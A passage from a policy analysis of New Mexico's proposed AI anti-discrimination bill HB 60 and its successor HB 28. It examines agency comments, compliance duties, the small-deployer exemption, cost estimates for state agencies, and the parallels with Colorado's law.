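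Both versions of HB 60 required developers to disclose which metrics they had used, but did not choose between such tests. They left it to existing law to determine whether a difference in treatment or impact was unlawful. This avoided writing a disputed formula into statute, but a company could have published good results on one metric without knowing whether its product was legal. The substitute required the state Department of Justice to consult AI experts, researchers, businesses and civil rights organisations, among others, when writing its rules, but did not require the department to choose a metric.

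Curry and Thackaberry raised the related problem that the bill had no criteria for detecting algorithmic discrimination. A developer had to warn its customers and the department of a "risk incident", which occurred when the developer discovered, or a deployer credibly reported, that a system had caused or probably caused such discrimination. The substitute left this definition unchanged.

Leakakos (2025) suggested in the Higher Education Department's *Agency Bill Analysis* that the bill might effectively stop companies from using black-box models, reasoning that it required an investigation into how a system worked after a credible report of bias. Neither version of the bill contains this requirement. The study of the hospital algorithm also shows that an investigator with the right data can sometimes find discrimination without a full account of how a model works.

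The duty to give reasons for a rejection better supports Leakakos's concern. With a black-box model, the landlord might have been able to say only that the score was low. Neither version specified whether that would be enough.

### Drafting comments from state staff

The substitute addressed several of the more technical comments on the introduced bill. Mendez noted in the state Department of Justice's analysis that companies could label their submissions "proprietary information", although New Mexico's public records law protects only trade secrets by name. The Health Care Authority wanted definitions of "model cards" and "dataset cards", which are short standard documents describing an AI model or its data.

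| Comment on the introduced bill | Made by | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "proprietary information" or expressly exempt it from disclosure | Mendez | Deleted it and kept "trade secret" |
| The reference to municipal laws might let a city alter or limit the act | Mendez | Kept the reference |
| Add hospice care, and services that "maintain" health | Curry and Thackaberry | Added both |
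| Define "model cards" and "dataset cards" | Curry and Thackaberry | Dropped both terms and listed the required information |
| Cover every protected group in summaries of training data | Curry and Thackaberry | Still listed only age, ethnicity, gender and race |
| Define "continued learning" | Curry and Thackaberry | Added no definition |
| Define "deploy" more specifically, for example as hosting a system | Bedeaux | Redefined it as to "put into effect, host or otherwise commercialize" |

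According to its text, Chandler's 2026 bill, House Bill 28, would have required human review of appeals, as the Health Care Authority had proposed for HB 60.

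## Compliance costs and innovation for businesses and state agencies

Critics of HB 60 objected to its paperwork as well as to the lawsuits it might bring. Most of the recurring work fell on deployers, and both versions of the bill had the same main duties:

| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Give customers documentation on a system's uses, data, limits and bias tests | Developer | On supplying the system |
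| Post a summary of high-risk systems and how their risks are managed | Developer | Update within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Run a risk management programme that meets state standards | Deployer | Continuously, with regular reviews |
| Complete an impact assessment | Deployer | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Keep assessments and related records | Deployer | At least three years after "final deployment" |
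| Post a summary of high-risk systems and the information used | Deployer | Update at least once a year |
| Check systems already in use for discrimination | Deployer | Once: by 1 March 2027 (introduced bill) or 120 days after the state's rules (substitute) |

Some provisions reduced deployers' work. A deployer could assess a group of comparable systems together and had to include only information it reasonably knew or could get. The substitute also let deployers reuse a developer's documentation, but it required more from developers. The introduced bill required them to help with impact assessments by supplying "model cards, dataset cards or previous impact assessments". The substitute called for "comprehensive information", including "all model input data and training data". Read literally, this wording might have required developers to hand over the training data itself, although they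 could withhold trade secrets and had to comply only "to the extent feasible".

No known document estimates what these duties would have cost businesses.

### Record keeping and security

The Electronic Transactions Association agreed that companies should keep past reports but called it "unduly cumbersome" to keep every earlier assessment and all the records behind each one. A lender that used one credit-scoring system for ten years would have had to keep the first assessment for about twelve years. But storing documents is fairly cheap, and old assessments could show when a company first knew about a bias, which matters under a duty of care that covers known risks.

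ETA also said it was unclear when "final deployment" would occur for a model in continuous use. In the introduced bill, deploying a system meant using it, so the phrase most naturally meant the last use. The substitute's wording, "put into effect," strengthened ETA's complaint because final deployment could then mean the day a system's last version went live.

ETA also asked for the bill to drop companies' duty to report whether they had used a system as its developer intended. It called this duty "incredibly difficult and burdensome", but didn't mention in its letter that the duty applied only to assessments that followed a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination.

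ETA argued that impact assessments would describe the data used to customise a system and how a company monitored it, so criminals who obtained one could target that data through phishing or learn how to avoid detection. But HB 60 did not make the assessments public. A deployer had to give them to the state Department of Justice only on request, and the public records exemption then applied. The assessments could still leak, and on that point ETA's case was stronger against the introduced bill, because only the substitute had an express security exception for deployers.

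These exceptions limited what a company had to disclose, but it still had to write the assessment. A company that withheld trade secrets also had to notify consumers and give a basis for withholding them.

The deployer's website notice was more public than the assessments, and it had to contain "a detailed explanation of the nature, source and extent" of the information the deployer collected and used. ETA's letter does not discuss the notice.

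### Small businesses and a patchwork of state laws

Richards argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that HB 60 would add to a "growing patchwork" of state AI laws, which would harm existing uses of AI and stifle innovation. A company that sells the same hiring software in several states has to meet each state's rules, so the cost of a patchwork depends on how much those rules differ. Chandler had modelled HB 60 on Colorado's law, and both versions of the bill accepted an assessment written for another law if it was similar in scope and met all of HB 60's requirements. Deployers would still have had some extra work under HB 60, such as stating whether their test data came only from New Mexico, only from other states or from both.

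Closer alignment with Colorado's law might not have satisfied the Chamber. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *Agency Bill Analysis* of a later bill (Sabo, 2026) reports that the Chamber had also criticised Colorado's law, saying it might discourage small businesses from adopting AI.

In both states the Chamber wanted lawmakers to find gaps in existing law and fill only those. Richards wrote that the Chamber knew of no analysis showing where New Mexico's laws already applied to AI and where they fell short. None of the known agency analyses does this, so the criticism was fair. Consumer Reports had identified a gap in enforcement. Richards also warned of possible conflicts between HB 60 and current state law, but named none. ETA was more specific about its own industry, pointing out that the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already governs lending decisions made with AI, though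 this does not help with hiring or housing decisions.

Richards's figures all concern AI in general:

- **$15.7 trillion:** PwC's estimate of what AI will add to the global economy by 2030.
- **98%:** the share of small businesses using tools that are "in some way AI-enabled".
- **"Nearly three-quarters":** the share of small businesses actively using AI that say limiting access to it would harm their growth.

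The 98% figure is a poor measure of HB 60's reach, because most of the bill's duties applied only to high-risk systems. A shop that used AI to write advertisements would not have had to complete an impact assessment. Richards also wrote that a "significant number" of small companies were avoiding AI because of legal or compliance concerns. That claim is more relevant to the bill, but the letter includes no number and does not link the concerns to a particular law. In the public notice of its own letter, SIIA also called for legislation that fostered innovation but did not estimate what HB 60 would cost.

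According to Sackett's analysis, the Economic Development Department warned that if businesses found the act too burdensome, deployers could stop offering their services in New Mexico and developers could choose not to locate there. The analysis gives no cost figure and names no company that had considered either step.

Withdrawing a service from New Mexico was a more plausible response than moving out of the state, since withdrawal would have ended a company's duties under the act. Moving would have achieved much less because the substitute applied to developers that did business in New Mexico and made a system available for use there, wherever they had their offices. A Texas company selling résumé-screening software to New Mexico employers would have had the same duties as a rival in Albuquerque.

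Sackett also found it unclear how the bill would affect companies that sell AI only to other businesses. Both versions covered such companies if their customers used the product to make consequential decisions, as with the screening software. A system for planning delivery routes would not usually have been high-risk.

Not every agency thought compliance would be hard. In the Department of Public Safety's *Agency Bill Analysis*, Augustine (2025) wrote that the act's focus on high-risk systems made compliance easier. Some requirements still looked challenging to Augustine because developers understand so little of what happens inside AI systems, but the technology might improve before the act took effect.

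### The exemption for small deployers

Richards's letter does not mention that HB 60 exempted some small deployers from impact assessments. The introduced bill based this exemption on the deployer's size, and the substitute based it on how many people the system affected.

Suppose a firm with 30 full-time employees buys a system and uses it to screen 400 job applicants, all New Mexico residents. The firm could have qualified under the introduced bill because it had fewer than 50 full-time employees. It could not have qualified under the substitute, which required that the system affect fewer than 50 consumers. A large company that screened only a few New Mexicans could have qualified under the substitute but not under the introduced bill.

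| Deployer | Introduced bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 employees, 400 applicants | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
| 30 employees, 40 applicants | Could be exempt | Could be exempt |
| 5,000 employees, 40 applicants | Not exempt | Could be exempt |

The substitute's test fit the bill's purpose better, since a biased system does more harm when it screens more people. But the test was worse for small firms that receive many applications. It also set no period for counting consumers, so a firm that screened 30 people a year might have lost the exemption in its second year.

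Both versions had four further conditions, and a deployer had to meet them all:

1. It did not use its own data to train the system.
2. It used the system only for the purposes that the developer had disclosed.
3. It made any impact assessment supplied by the developer available to consumers.
4. The system continued to learn from data other than the deployer's own.

The last condition is probably a drafting mistake. Read literally, it ruled out any firm whose system had stopped learning before the firm bought it. The drafters may have meant that if a system kept learning, it should not learn from the deployer's data. The third condition could have made public some of the information that worried ETA, although the developer could first remove trade secrets and details that would put its own security at risk.

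Bedeaux correctly said that all the conditions had to be met. Hilla's summary could suggest that having fewer than 50 consumers, or not training the system on one's own data, was enough by itself.

An exempt firm would have avoided the impact assessments, their record keeping and the one-off check of existing systems. It would still have needed a risk management programme and a website notice, and would still have had to give applicants notice, reasons and a chance to appeal. Richards's concern about small firms therefore had some basis in the introduced bill, and more in the substitute.

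### State agencies and the proposed exemption

The introduced bill applied to any "person" who used an AI system but did not define "person". Clack, at the Department of Information Technology, assumed that the term included state agencies. Bedeaux was less sure and posed a question for legislators about whether the bill was meant to regulate agencies and public schools.

Clack warned that unless the legislature provided money, the act would "impede or prevent" agencies from adopting AI for tasks such as licensing and benefits. These may have been poor examples, because HB 60's list of consequential decisions included health care, housing and employment, but not licences or public benefits as such. Colorado's list also included "an essential government service", as Sabo noted.

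The department's proposed amendment would have exempted state agencies from the act and placed them under separate oversight. Before developing or deploying any AI system, an agency would have had to submit a plan covering the system's operational, financial and technical risks and get it approved. The department and the Office of Cybersecurity would have written rules on bias, privacy and security, and reviewed deployments every year. The department and the office would each have needed one more employee.

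The amendment was stricter than HB 60 in that it required advance approval and covered every AI system, not only high-risk ones. But it included no right to notice, reasons or an appeal. If a state agency rejected a job applicant partly because of an AI system's score, the applicant would have had to rely on the agency's internal checks or on other laws. The department was not neutral about the proposal, which would have given it more authority.

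Bedeaux mentioned the broader option of defining "person" to exclude government entities and the state's political subdivisions. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, which Bedeaux cited, many states have begun to regulate government use of AI separately. Separate rules may cost agencies less. In 2026, the courts' *Agency Bill Analysis* of Senate Bill 68, a bill on government use of AI, predicted no cost because the requirements fitted the courts' existing approach.

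The Judiciary Committee instead defined a deployer as "a person or public entity". Hilla wrote that the substitute explicitly made state agencies both developers and deployers. This is right about deployers, but the definition of a developer refers to a person or entity "doing business in New Mexico" and does not mention public entities.

### What agencies expected to pay

The only known dollar estimate is from the courts. In the Administrative Office of the Courts' *Agency Bill Analysis* of the introduced bill, Hayne (2025) wrote that the office would need an AI compliance team of at least three people, costing $390,000 a year. The budget table lists $130,000 for fiscal year 2025, $390,000 for 2026 and $400,000 for 2027, a total of $920,000. Hilla's report cites the $400,000 figure.

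The estimate was probably too high for the bill as written. More than half of the total was for years before fiscal 2027, when the act would have taken effect. Hayne also expected the team to write risk policies and track disclosures for "both general and high-risk AI systems", including internet-connected devices, although HB 60 required impact assessments only for high-risk systems. Augustine predicted no cost to the Department of Public Safety because of how the bill defined a consequential decision.

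The state Department of Justice would have had to write and enforce the rules. Mendez noted that HB 60 provided no money for this, but said the department could request it in its fiscal 2027 budget. Brulotte (2025), in the Office of Broadband Access and Expansion's *Agency Bill Analysis*, called the bill "an unfunded mandate" for the department. Bedeaux cited the department's analysis as describing a "significant but indeterminate" cost, but Mendez's text describes only a "foreseeable" workload.

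The fiscal impact report on the introduced bill listed the cost to the state as "minimal". For the substitute, Hilla changed this to "indeterminate but substantial" from fiscal 2027, citing the department's stronger obligations and the explicit inclusion of agencies. The second reason is weaker than the first if the introduced bill already covered agencies, as Clack believed. Hilla also expected the courts' costs to rise, but gave no new figure.

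Hilla also named systems that the act might affect, including the Health Care Authority's central Medicaid system. The authority planned to add AI to that system in a way that Hilla thought the substitute would cover. The authority believed it had no high-risk software, but it was referring only to the systems it already used.

### Schools, local governments and penalties

Schools would have had new duties only if they used AI for consequential decisions. Bedeaux thought that public schools were unlikely to be using AI to refuse enrolment, but that it might be used in college admissions. Leakakos wrote that colleges could require vendors to supply some of the documentation, but would still have to do part of the work themselves and might need extra staff.

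Hilla reported that some school districts used AI to track absences and worried that schools lacked the technical expertise to comply. Tracking absences would not have been a consequential decision in itself, particularly after the committee removed "educational opportunity" from the list of such decisions.

Local governments had a similar problem with expertise, and Hilla said it was unclear which of them the act would cover. The substitute does not define "public entity". A local housing authority that scored applicants for homes would clearly have been covered, because housing is on the bill's list. A police department would probably have had duties only for decisions such as hiring.

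Hilla noted that the Unfair Practices Act mainly targets businesses, and was unsure how the attorney general would apply it to a state agency that broke the law. Hilla also could not tell whether the Department of Information Technology would have to report discrimination in systems that it only oversaw. Hayne thought enforcement was weak in general, writing that there were "no serious penalties for serial noncompliance".

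### Colorado's delay and House Bill 28

Colorado's law had not taken effect when New Mexico considered HB 60, so neither side could use it to show what compliance cost. Colorado postponed the law's start from early 2026 to July 2026, according to Sabo, and later replaced the law.

Chandler's 2026 bill, House Bill 28, kept HB 60's protections for individuals but apparently dropped most of its compliance programme. The Higher Education Department's *Agency Bill Analysis* described HB 60 as having "a broader scope" (Leakakos, 2026). The comparison below relies on agency summaries of HB 28.

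| Provision | HB 60 (substitute) | HB 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, reasons and correction of data | Required | Required |
| Human review of appeals | Only if technically feasible | Required |
| Consumer suits for court orders and attorney fees | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use by public bodies | Covered | Covered |
| Risk management programmes and impact assessments | Required | Not in the summaries |
| AI companions | No specific rules | Must tell users they are AI at the start of a session and at least every 30 minutes |

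The smaller bill drew lower cost estimates. Sabo expected a "minimal administrative cost" for the courts, plus the cost of any new cases. That estimate is not directly comparable with Hayne's $390,000, because only Hayne estimated what the courts would spend as users of AI. In the Regulation and Licensing Department's *Agency Bill Analysis*, Schrope (2026) predicted little or no extra cost even if the department began using AI for consequential decisions, because it already offered hearings and appeals.

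In Sackett (2026), the Economic Development Department repeated its warning about HB 60 almost word for word, including the suggestion that companies might avoid New Mexico. HB 28 apparently imposed far fewer duties, so the warning seems to reflect a general concern about regulating AI rather than an assessment of either bill's costs.

Pardo (2026) added a concern about federal policy to the patchwork argument, warning in the Department of Information Technology's *Agency Bill Analysis* that HB 28 might conflict with an executive order of 11 December 2025, in which President Trump sought to limit state regulation of AI. Pardo said the state could face legal challenges and restrictions on federal funding, and suggested exempting small businesses or low-risk uses. But Pardo also wrote that without HB 28, consumers would "lack essential protections", which is the closest any of these analyses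 comes to supporting the bill.

No business or consumer group is known to have submitted a letter or testimony on HB 28. Groups had little time to do so, because the bill lasted only sixteen days after its filing on 5 January, according to FastDemocracy.
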